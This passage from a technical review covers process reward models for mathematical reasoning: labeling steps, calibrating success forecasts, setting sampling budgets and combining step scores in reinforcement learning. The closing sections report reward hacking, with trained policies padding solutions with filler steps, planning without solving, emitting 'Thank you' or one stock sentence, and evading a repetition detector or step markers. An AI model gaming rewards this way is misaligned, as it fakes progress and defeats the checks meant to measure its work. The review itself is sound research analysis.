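| Rollouts | 62.3% | 91.2% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge model | 44.0% | 99.0% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| Human | 53.1% | 95.3% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

On grade-school problems, rollout labels gave the best result. The solver rarely fails from a sound step there, so a failed rollout usually indicates a mistake. On olympiad problems, the model trained on rollout labels flagged more than half of the sound solutions, as one would expect if its training data labeled many correct steps as wrong because the solver couldn't finish the problem. The model trained on judge labels raised few false alarms, but it missed or misplaced three-quarters of the mistakes.

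The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 61.2 when Zheng and colleagues tested it directly on ProcessBench, so a weak judge can't be the whole explanation. The judge is about ten times larger than the model trained on its labels, and it reads the whole solution and writes out its reasoning.

The damage from rollout labels is clearest for solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake. These labels are based on whether the solver succeeds, so they do little to train a model to flag mistakes that the solver usually recovers from. ProcessBench contains 259 solutions of this kind from Omni-MATH. The same 7-billion-parameter model located the mistake in 1.2% of them when trained on the original Math-Shepherd dataset, compared with 28.2% when trained on PRM800K.

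Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only when the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter, and training on them gave roughly the same $F_1$ as training on all the judge labels. They trained the two models they released on a larger dataset, which the filter reduced from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the mistake in 64.5% of the 259 solutions that reached the right answer.

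After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. Accuracy fell when the researchers required more than one successful rollout before calling a step correct. Both results make sense if the goal is to detect mistakes. A correct step on a hard problem may lead to success only a quarter of the time, and a soft label of 0.25 would train the model to give that step a low score.

The same paper tests Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model trained only on finished work, which normally gives one score to a complete solution. The researchers cut each solution after every step and had the model score the pieces separately. It reached an average $F_1$ of 38.9, higher than several models built to score steps. However, it marked only 46.1% of correct GSM8K solutions as error-free, even though these were the easiest problems.

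### What later steps add

Later steps can provide evidence about whether the current step is correct, although they can't change whether it is. For example, a mistake becomes easy to see if a later line substitutes a value back into the equation and the two sides don't match. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues measured how much this evidence affects GPRM, which reads the whole solution and its own judgments of earlier steps before it judges the current one.

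Removing the later steps lowered the 4-billion-parameter version's $F_1$ on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3. The main problem was placing the mistake at the wrong step, which happened in 37.6% of cases without later steps and 15.7% with them. The researchers attribute much of this to detours, where a step looks wrong until later reasoning justifies it. On PRMBench, the score fell only from 72.9 to 71.6, perhaps because an artificial change to one step is often visible in the step itself.

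The 16-point drop probably overstates the value of later steps. The model tested appears to have learned to rely on them, and if so, removing them also gives it inputs unlike its training data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has no access to later steps, scored 73.5, so a reward model can reach about the same accuracy from the prefix alone. But it is larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison is rough.

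GPRM can score unfinished work only after the later steps are written. In a search that chooses among eight candidates at every step, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues completed each candidate before scoring it, which used 71.7% more tokens than scoring the candidates as they stood. Completing the candidates also changes the task, because the scorer now evaluates a possible continuation along with the prefix.

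### Consistency and the question

A solution can be internally consistent and still answer the wrong question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much reward models depend on the question by changing the models' input and measuring the effect on the scores. For process reward models, they used the score of the last step shown.

Deleting the question changed the scores least. Deleting all the reasoning and leaving only the final answer changed them most, and deleting the second half of the steps often had more effect than deleting the first half. Changing the numbers in the question affected the scores more than deleting the question, especially on GSM8K. Deleting only the question also changed the ranking of candidate solutions least, while deleting the first half of the reasoning changed it much more.

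The researchers also used the altered inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. The Skywork reward models selected from 16 solutions per problem generated by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the RLHFlow reward models selected from eight generated by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model, 1.5B | Skywork process model, 7B | RLHFlow outcome model, 8B | RLHFlow process model, 8B |
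|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Everything | 66.5% | 67.4% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 67.2% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5% | 66.4% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6% | 64.5% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
| Question from another problem | 65.4% | 64.7% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores depend more on whether a solution is internally consistent than on whether it solves the problem. The results with missing questions support this, although a solution often repeats the important facts from the question. But reward models do use the question when they have it, since replacing it with one from another problem removed most or all of the benefit of selection for three of the four models. A more direct test would include solutions with correct reasoning based on a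 misreading of the question, which this experiment did not.

The row without the second half of the steps is the most relevant to unfinished work. For the Qwen model, choosing among solutions by scoring only their first halves was barely better than not selecting at all. For the weaker Llama model, scoring the first halves preserved 75% of the outcome model's benefit and 60% of the process model's. A weak solver probably makes more of its mistakes early, where a scorer can find them, while a strong solver's first halves may differ very little in quality.

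### Accuracy as more of the solution appears

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model separates right solutions from wrong ones when it sees only a prefix, and how this changes as the prefix gets longer. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The label is whether the solution eventually reached the right answer, so the test measures forecasting as well as finding mistakes.

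The study compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama reward model. The standard version learned from pairs of complete solutions, one right and one wrong, through the Bradley-Terry loss. The *goal-conditioned* version had a second loss on the network's internal representation of the text. This loss pulls the representation at one point in a right solution towards the representation at a later point in the same solution, and pushes it away from representations in the wrong solution. This gives the model a training signal in the middle of solutions without step labels.

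On complete solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, the goal-conditioned model's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.09 higher than the standard model's. On partial solutions, both models tended to improve when given more of the solution. The goal-conditioned model improved fairly steadily and was usually more accurate. The standard model's accuracy was more erratic and sometimes dropped sharply as more text was added, which fits the earlier evidence that training on complete outputs leaves scores for partial outputs poorly determined.

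Like correlations that mix prompts, these figures may flatter both models, because a reward model could score above 0.5 just by recognising easy problems.

Nath and colleagues also used the goal-conditioned model to discard solutions. At each token, they compared the model's internal representation with the average representation of correct solutions in the training data, and they discarded a solution if the similarity ever fell below zero. They then took a majority vote among the solutions that remained from 50 attempts. On MATH, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 59.6%, and stopping each rejected solution when its similarity first fell below zero would have saved 55.6% of the tokens. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0%, and stopping early would have saved 25.5% of the tokens.

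The filter was much less accurate about individual solutions than these gains suggest. On MATH it discarded 65.6% of all solutions, which raised the share of correct ones among those left from 40.2% to 52.0%. Those figures imply it discarded about 72% of the wrong solutions but also about 55% of the correct ones. Majority voting can tolerate such losses as long as the filter discards a larger share of the wrong solutions than of the correct ones, but a system with only one solution to continue could not.

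## Predicting whether unfinished reasoning will succeed

A system that must decide whether to continue a solution, sample another or give up needs to estimate the solution's chance of success, not just detect mistakes in it. Developers therefore often treat a process reward model's score as the probability of success, but in most tests so far, the scores have been too high.

### Scores against measured success rates

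*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between a reward model's scores and measured success rates. The researchers cut solutions from six language models after every step and sampled eight rollouts from each prefix. The success rate is the share of those rollouts that reached the right answer. The scores came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the two process reward models that Zhang and colleagues released.

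The problems came from MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH dataset, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which together have 60 problems. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after a correction described below. The two R1 policies are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by its R1 model.

| Policy | MATH500: solved in one attempt | MATH500: raw error | MATH500: corrected error | AIME: solved in one attempt | AIME: raw error | AIME: corrected error |
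|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the raw error is overestimation. Park and colleagues computed a version of the Brier score that counts only predictions above the measured success rate. This version accounted for 92% of the full score for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 and 97% for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME.

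They conclude that the overestimation is worst for weak policies and hard problems. The MATH500 results fit this, but on AIME the error was largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest policy there, and smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, the weakest. If almost all the error is overestimation, the reward model gave average scores of roughly 0.65 to R1-Qwen-7B's AIME prefixes and 0.24 to Llama-3.2-1B's. It apparently identified much of Llama-3.2-1B's work as bad, while R1-Qwen-7B's failed attempts probably contained fewer obvious mistakes.

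### Why the scores are too high

The explanation that Park and colleagues propose is that the reward model sees the problem and the steps but not which policy will continue.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this cause from ordinary prediction error. Let $r$ be the score, $q^{\pi_1}$ the success probability under the policy whose rollouts supplied the training labels, and $q^{\pi_2}$ the success probability under the policy now in use. Then

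$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2}).$$

If a reward model gives a prefix a score of 0.8, but the original policy would succeed from there 70% of the time and the new policy 40% of the time, the score is 0.4 too high for the new policy. Of that error, 0.1 comes from the reward model and 0.3 from the change of policy.

They found both kinds of error in experiments on questions about images. When the policy stayed the same, errors centred on zero for a familiar type of problem but were much larger for a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weak 2-billion-parameter policy wrote the continuations, scores were too high on both familiar and unfamiliar problems.

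The results probably also depend on what the reward model learned to measure. Zhang and colleagues built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to judge whether steps are correct, not to forecast success. If the policy starts a problem correctly but can't finish it, those first steps still deserve a high score by that standard, so some of what Park and colleagues measured comes from using the score for something it wasn't designed to do.

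Overconfidence on hard problems also appears with finished answers, where a change in which model continues the text can't explain it. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, converted a 27-billion-parameter language model into a judge that outputs the probability that a finished answer is correct. On answers that a small policy wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of the same language model read in the usual way. But on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average prediction was 0.28, while the actual accuracy was 0.17.

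### How many solutions to sample

Suppose each new solution succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of $N$ solutions fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so to get at least one right answer with probability $C$, a system needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

solutions, rounded up. With $C = 0.99$, a score of 0.9 calls for two solutions. If the true success rate is 0.3, the system needs 13, and two will include a right answer only 51% of the time. The opposite mistake is less harmful: if the score is 0.3 and the true rate is 0.9, the system samples 11 solutions more than it needs but still gets its right answer.

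The formula also assumes that the system picks a right answer whenever it has one. If the reward model picks badly, the system will fall short of $C$ even if every probability is exact.

Park and colleagues used this rule to decide how many solutions to sample for each MATH500 problem, up to 64. The original reward model then chose among them. The numbers in brackets are the average numbers of solutions sampled.

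| Policy | One attempt | 64 for every problem | Budget from raw scores | Budget from corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% (1.04) | 46.2% (41) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% (1.04) | 62.2% (23) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% (1.04) | 83.7% (15) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% (1.04) | 85.7% (20) |

Trusting the raw scores removed the whole benefit of sampling. Under the rule, a problem gets a single solution only if its score is at least 0.99, so almost every problem must have scored that high.

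This is an extreme test, because the reward model scored each problem before the policy had written anything. An empty solution contains no mistakes, so a model that judges correctness so far could reasonably give it a score close to 1. Math-Shepherd's reward model, which learned from rollouts, gave less extreme scores. Its raw scores led to about 5.5 solutions per problem, and correcting them helped much less. Llama-3.1-8B reached 54.2% accuracy with raw scores and 54.5% with corrected scores, which required almost three times as many solutions.

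The researchers also set budgets during beam search, where the reward model scores real prefixes. With R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, ordinary beam search reached 82.8%, and a version that adjusted how many continuations to sample from each prefix reached 87.4% with 37% of the computation. Each figure comes from a single run. All the beam searches used corrected scores, so they don't show how much raw scores would have hurt the results.

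On AIME, corrected scores led the system to use between 91% and 100% of the maximum budget. Under this rule, any problem with an estimated success rate below about 7% gets all 64 solutions, so the problems least likely to be solved receive the most computation. Park and colleagues note that a system could instead return "I don't know" or pass the problem to a stronger model.

### Correcting the scores

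The simplest correction is *temperature scaling*. A process reward model typically produces a number $z$ and converts it to a score $\sigma(z)$. Temperature scaling changes this to $\sigma(z/T)$, where $T$ is a single constant fitted on known outcomes. A score of 0.9 falls to 0.75 with $T=2$ and to 0.55 with $T=10$, but it stays above 0.5 however large $T$ is, so temperature scaling can't correct it to a true success rate of 0.3.

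Two other standard methods can make larger changes. *Histogram binning* replaces each score with the average success rate of prefixes with similar scores, and *isotonic regression* fits a curve that never decreases. But both give every prefix with the same raw score the same corrected value. If a score of 0.9 means an 85% chance of success on an easy problem and a 20% chance on a competition problem, no single corrected value can be right for both. Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak policies, whose scores were almost all too high, but generally failed to carry over from MATH to AIME.

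They therefore retrained a small part of the reward model so that the correction could depend on the problem and the steps as well as the score. The training data came from 500 other MATH problems, with eight solutions per problem and eight rollouts from every prefix. At 20 steps per solution, that is 640,000 rollouts for each policy.

Even a score that is right on average can make the system sample too few solutions. Suppose the reward model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of prefix, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3. Its best single estimate is 0.6, and at that rate six solutions are enough to include a right answer at least 99% of the time. For the kind with the 0.3 rate, six solutions include a right answer only 88% of the time. To avoid this, the system needs an estimate that is rarely above the true rate.

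*Quantile regression* provides one. For a chosen level $\beta$, the reward model's prediction $\hat r$ for a prefix with measured success rate $\tilde p$ has the loss

$$L_\beta = \beta \max(0, \tilde p - \hat r) + (1-\beta)\max(0, \hat r - \tilde p).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes predicting too high nine times as much as predicting too low by the same amount. It is lowest when about 10% of measured rates fall below the prediction. In the example above, that prediction is 0.3, so the system samples 13 solutions. Park and colleagues trained the model to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% levels. They used the 10% level to set sampling budgets and the 50% level to measure calibration.

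They prove that with enough computation, this method finds a right answer with probability at least $C(1-\tilde\beta)$, where $\tilde\beta$ is at least as large as the chosen level $\beta$. For $C = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed probability is therefore at most 89%. The proof also assumes that new problems resemble those in the held-out data, so a correction fitted on MATH has no guarantee for AIME.

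The corrected AIME errors in the first table are very low, but a low calibration error is easy to achieve when nearly every attempt fails. A model that scored every prefix near zero would have a tiny calibration error for Llama-3.2-1B but would be useless for choosing between prefixes. Park and colleagues also report a measure that weights every range of scores equally, regardless of how many prefixes fall in it. By that measure, the AIME error fell only from 0.46 to 0.40 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.39 to 0.28 for Qwen-2.5-7B, so the rarer scores remained unreliable. On MATH500, the error for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 0.10 to 0.12.

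### Noise in the measured rates

These corrections depend on success rates that are themselves estimates. With $n$ rollouts from a prefix whose true success probability is $p$, the measured share has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.177 for eight rollouts and 0.125 for 16. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts per prefix.

The noise limits how low a Brier score can be. A reward model that predicted every success probability exactly would still score 0.031 on prefixes with $p = 0.5$ and eight rollouts. The noise affects the expected calibration error less, because that metric compares averages over many prefixes.

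Noise also distorts quantile regression. Suppose every prefix in a group has a success probability of exactly 0.5. The measured share of successful rollouts still varies between prefixes, and with eight rollouts per prefix, its 10% quantile is 0.25. Using a model that learned this quantile perfectly would lead to sampling 17 solutions, although a success rate of 0.5 requires only seven. At low quantiles, this error is safe because it leads to too many samples rather than too few, but it wastes computation.

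Very low success rates are the hardest to measure. A prefix with a 1% chance of success produces no successes in eight rollouts 92% of the time, which makes it look the same as one that can never succeed. Yet 459 rollouts from that 1% prefix would have a 99% chance of including at least one correct answer.

### Reward models that report their own uncertainty

Three models from 2026 predict a range of plausible success rates instead of a single number. The simplest is BetaPRM, the model from Li and colleagues that outputs an estimate and its concentration. It represents the plausible values with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. If the estimate is $\mu$ and the concentration is $\kappa$, the standard deviation is

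$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

An estimate of 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.20 when $\kappa = 4$ and 0.05 when $\kappa = 99$. Training adjusts both the estimate and $\kappa$ to maximize the probability of the observed number of successes among 16 rollouts. It therefore penalizes a wrong estimate more when the distribution is narrow.

BetaPRM adds the width of the distribution, which lets a system treat a confident prediction of 0.7 differently from an uncertain one. Li and colleagues present the method as a remedy for noisy labels, but noise does not bias ordinary training, because random errors cancel out when the model learns an average over similar prefixes.

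The adaptive method stops sampling once one solution is reliably ahead, meaning its pessimistic estimate exceeds the optimistic estimate for every other solution. On the MathVision benchmark, it reached 26.0% accuracy with 965,000 tokens. The same procedure reached 22.4% with 1,225,000 tokens when it used an ordinary process reward model and calculated uncertainty from the score alone. Ignoring uncertainty altogether used only 738,000 tokens but reached 21.4%. The comparison changes both the reward model and the uncertainty measure, so better reward scores may account for part of the gain.

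BetaPRM does not correct for a change of policy. Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to address both errors in their equation. It has 20 small scoring heads on top of one shared network. Another network learns which heads best explain the rollout counts for prefixes like the current one, and gives those heads more weight. The model then shifts weight towards lower-scoring heads by multiplying each head's weight by $e^{-r/0.05}$, where $r$ is the head's score. If two heads start with equal weight and give scores of 0.9 and 0.7, the lower one gets 98% of the weight.

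All figures are averages over four sets of questions about images, with InternVL3-8B as the policy. For the lower part of the table, the methods could also learn from that policy's rollouts on a fifth of the training prefixes.

| Method | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Accuracy, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 0.209 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
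| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.186 | 56.5% |
| *With the policy's own rollouts:* | | | |
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.280 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.297 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | 0.167 | 0.187 | 56.0% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.123 | 0.126 | 56.8% |

BetaPRM was no better calibrated than the ordinary model, as one would expect if label noise isn't the reason scores are too high. BayesianPRM's calibration error fell from 0.186 to 0.126 when the rollouts in the held-out fifth were replaced with the policy's own. This supports the view that scores depend on which model continues the reasoning.

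The overestimation in these tests is more likely to come from unfamiliar problems than from a weaker policy. The original labels came from the InternVL2.5 series, and InternVL3-8B solves problems better than the InternVL2.5 model of the same size. Unless larger models generated most of the original rollouts, switching to InternVL3-8B should have made the scores too low.

Shifting weight to the lowest scores helps with overestimation, whatever its cause, but would make underestimation worse. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the correction works in only one direction and that someone has to set its strength by hand.

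The remaining model addresses a flaw in quantile regression, which predicts each level separately and so can put the 90% level below the 80% level. This is impossible for a real distribution. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, prevent it with *optimal transport*, a method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. In one dimension, optimal transport keeps points in order. A network built to do the same can give the success rate at any level, and a higher level never produces a lower rate.

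A full distribution also allows a smaller budget than a single cautious estimate does. Ma and colleagues choose $N$ so that the chance of at least one success, averaged over the distribution, reaches $C$. For the prefixes with success rates of 0.9 or 0.3, this gives 11 solutions, compared with six when planning for the average rate and 13 when planning for the lower one.

With the same reward model and policies as Park and colleagues, a correction based on optimal transport cut the MATH500 calibration error from 0.44 to 0.08 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.19 to 0.03 for R1-Qwen-7B. These figures include problems used to fit the correction. On AIME, which was not used for fitting, the error fell from 0.77 to 0.42 for R1-Qwen-7B and stayed at 0.30 or above for every policy except Llama-3.2-1B.

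Ma and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues. Their raw errors are much larger, although both teams used the same published rollouts. Quantile regression also did far worse, with an AIME error of 0.43 for R1-Qwen-7B, compared with 0.07 in Park and colleagues' test. This is partly because Ma and colleagues fitted only a final layer on top of a frozen reward model, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted the network beneath it. Optimal transport therefore outperformed a weaker version of quantile regression, and the size of the raw errors evidently depends on details of the measurement. Both teams found that the raw scores are far too high.

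### When only the order matters

Picking the best of several solutions to one problem doesn't require calibrated scores, so Park and colleagues used the corrected scores to set budgets and the original scores to choose answers.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will choose good solutions. They found that another process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, was fairly well calibrated without any correction. But when it chose among 64 solutions from R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.6% for a single attempt to 62.8%. The badly calibrated Qwen reward model raised accuracy to 86.4%. In the tests by Qiao and colleagues, the largest calibration error was more than twice the smallest, but best-of-16 accuracy varied by only 2.4 percentage points.

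Some forms of training need the differences between scores to be right, as well as their order. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that subtract the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. This removes any error shared by the whole group, so scores of 0.9 and 0.7 have the same effect as true success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. Full calibration is necessary only for decisions that use the absolute score, such as how many solutions to sample, when to give up or which of two different problems is harder.

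### Beyond mathematics

Park et al. and Ma et al. tested only mathematical problems, and both list this as a limitation. Three of the four image benchmarks that Qiao et al. used are also mathematical. On the fourth, MMStar, which covers a wider range of questions, BayesianPRM reduced the calibration error from 0.27 to 0.22, a smaller improvement than on two of the mathematical benchmarks.

Researchers in other fields have begun to study the same problem. Yao and colleagues predict whether unfinished runs of coding agents will succeed, but they aim to rank runs correctly within a task and do not require calibrated probabilities. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) deals with robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. It fits predictions to data on which tasks succeeded, and the target is again the probability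 of success given what has happened so far.

Mathematics, code and robot tasks have checkable outcomes. Essays and advice usually have no agreed test of success, so only another reward model can score rollouts from a half-written response. A forecast could then be perfectly calibrated to that model's scores and still repeat all of its mistakes.

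## Rewarding each step of a mathematical solution

The accuracy figures so far were mostly measured on solutions that a policy generated without optimising for the reward model's scores. A search or training run that optimises the step scores favours prefixes that the reward model overrates. It also exploits the rule that combines the step scores into one reward, which can happen even if every score is accurate.

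### Searching for high scores

In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search guided by a process reward model. Beam search did better when compute was limited. Its lead shrank as compute increased, and on easy problems more search lowered accuracy. Some of the solutions beam search selected ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

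As with best-of-N, a larger search is more likely to select a prefix that the reward model has misjudged. The policy usually solves easy problems anyway, so the search has few wrong answers to fix and could lose many correct ones by selecting misjudged prefixes. On harder problems that the policy could sometimes solve, beam search kept its advantage.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes a step that a reward model scored 0.973 even though its conditions were impossible, requiring $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, and $y$ to be at least 4 and at most −4. The search ended in a wrong answer. An overrated prefix like this can do more harm in beam search than in best-of-N, because its continuations can replace every other candidate.

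### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning normally trains a policy to maximise its total reward. If each step's reward is its score, the total depends on the number of steps as well as their quality. Suppose a reward model estimates the chance of success, starting at 0.5. Two filler steps, such as restating the question, leave the estimate at 0.5, and a real step then raises it to 0.9. The scores add up to 1.9 with the filler and 0.9 without it, although both solutions reach an equally good position. This can happen even when every estimate is exactly right. If each step's reward is instead the change in the estimate, the total is 0.4 either way, because the filler steps add zero.

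The effect of other rules depends on what the scores measure. The table repeats the example with a reward model that scores correctness so far. The starting score is 1, each filler step scores 1, and the real step scores 0.95.

| Rule | Success estimates, no filler | Success estimates, filler | Correctness scores, no filler | Correctness scores, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 2.95 |
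| Average score | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Lowest score | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum of changes | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that rewarding a model with summed step scores can reduce its accuracy. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward for correct answers, and in some runs added the step scores of a process reward model trained on rollout labels. Accuracy on MATH rose from 24.9% to 30.6% with the correct-answer reward alone. With the summed step scores added, it fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training problems and continued to fall.

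The policy had learned to write many short, useless steps. One sample solution to a question about a number sequence received a total reward of 146.42, whereas the reward for a correct answer was only 5 in the main experiments. The solution's opening steps, such as "Understand pattern", scored above 0.9. A later step that read only "nothing" scored 0.13. That low score was reasonable, but because it was above zero, the step still added to the total reward.

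One remedy for padding is to prevent any step from earning a positive reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of its estimated probability of being correct. A step judged certain to be correct then earns zero and any other step earns a negative reward, so adding steps can't raise the total. Gao and colleagues' *Clip* method has a similar effect because it subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. Both rules also need a reward for correct answers, because otherwise a policy could avoid every loss by writing nothing.

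Their other method, *Delta*, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. From any step onwards, these differences add up to that step's score, so later filler can't increase the step's credit. Delta reached 30.7%, and the two methods together reached 31.4%. Most of the benefit came from avoiding the collapse, since training on correct answers alone reached 30.6%.

### Taking the lowest score

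In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem with a reward model trained on PRM800K. The model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, about the same as the one Zheng and colleagues trained on that dataset. When they summed its scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, even when they also rewarded correct answers on some problems. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

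A nine-step solution from their training data shows how this happens. The first three steps planned the solution and scored highly. The remaining six tried to carry out the plan, and several received negative scores for mistakes. Training credits each step with its own score plus all later ones, so the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps received negative credit. One of those six scored about 0.9, but the negative scores after it outweighed this. The policy therefore learned to plan without solving, and in one later example it listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression without calculating its value.

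Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in the solution, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share its credit because they led to it, and steps after it have no effect. To fit this into ordinary training code, the researchers use a smooth approximation that rescales each score before adding them up:

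$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i .$$

The fraction gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score when $T$ is small. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the rescaled scores add up to about 0.20. Adding steps can't raise the total above the highest single score.

The researchers compared training with only step scores, training with only checks of the final answer, and training with step scores on all 8,000 problems plus answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

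| Policy | Before training | Answer checks on all problems | Step scores only | Step scores, answer checks on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the advantage of combining the two rewards comes almost entirely from the AMC23 benchmark, where the combination reached 82.5% accuracy and the other methods each reached 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%. The other two policies improved more evenly across benchmarks. The results still suggest that step scores can replace most of the known answers that training would otherwise need.

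Results from the best checkpoint leave out what happened later in training. In every run that used only step scores, the policy eventually started to exploit them. For one Qwen2.5-Math policy, this began at update 270, when the step reward rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy eventually wrote only "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The researchers explain that the reward model processes text from left to right, so its score for such a step can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. A high score is defensible as a judgement of correctness so far, but training uses it as a grade for a finished solution.

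Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues saw the same collapse with a stronger reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, using the lowest step score in each solution as the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

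Adding answer checks to a tenth of the problems prevented this in PURE's main runs, because an empty answer always fails the check. But training still collapsed at update 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B. A few long, repetitive solutions with correct answers had appeared, and within five updates the policy had learned to repeat itself. Treating such solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the policy began repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

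### Changing what counts as a step

The policy also controls where each step ends. In PURE, a double line break marks the end of a step. One version of the method compared each step's reward with the average step reward of other solutions to the same problem. The policy learned to leave out the line breaks, so the whole solution counted as one step.

Subtracting an average reward from every step penalizes solutions that are split into more steps. Suppose a solution has a total reward of 1 and the average is 0.1 per step. The solution is left with 0.9 if it is written as one step and 0 if it is written as ten. Cheng and colleagues avoided this bias by averaging over tokens and dividing by the maximum length of a solution instead of its number of steps.

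The same bias appears in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025). Its reward model is a language model that judges each step of a finished solution and then the solution as a whole. One training method divides the reward for each step by the number of steps, then subtracts an average over all steps of all solutions. With this method, the policy learned to put its entire solution between one pair of step markers. The reward model still tried to divide the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough to earn the full step reward.

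Another method led to the opposite behaviour. The reward for a solution with $n$ steps, of which $k$ are correct, was

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

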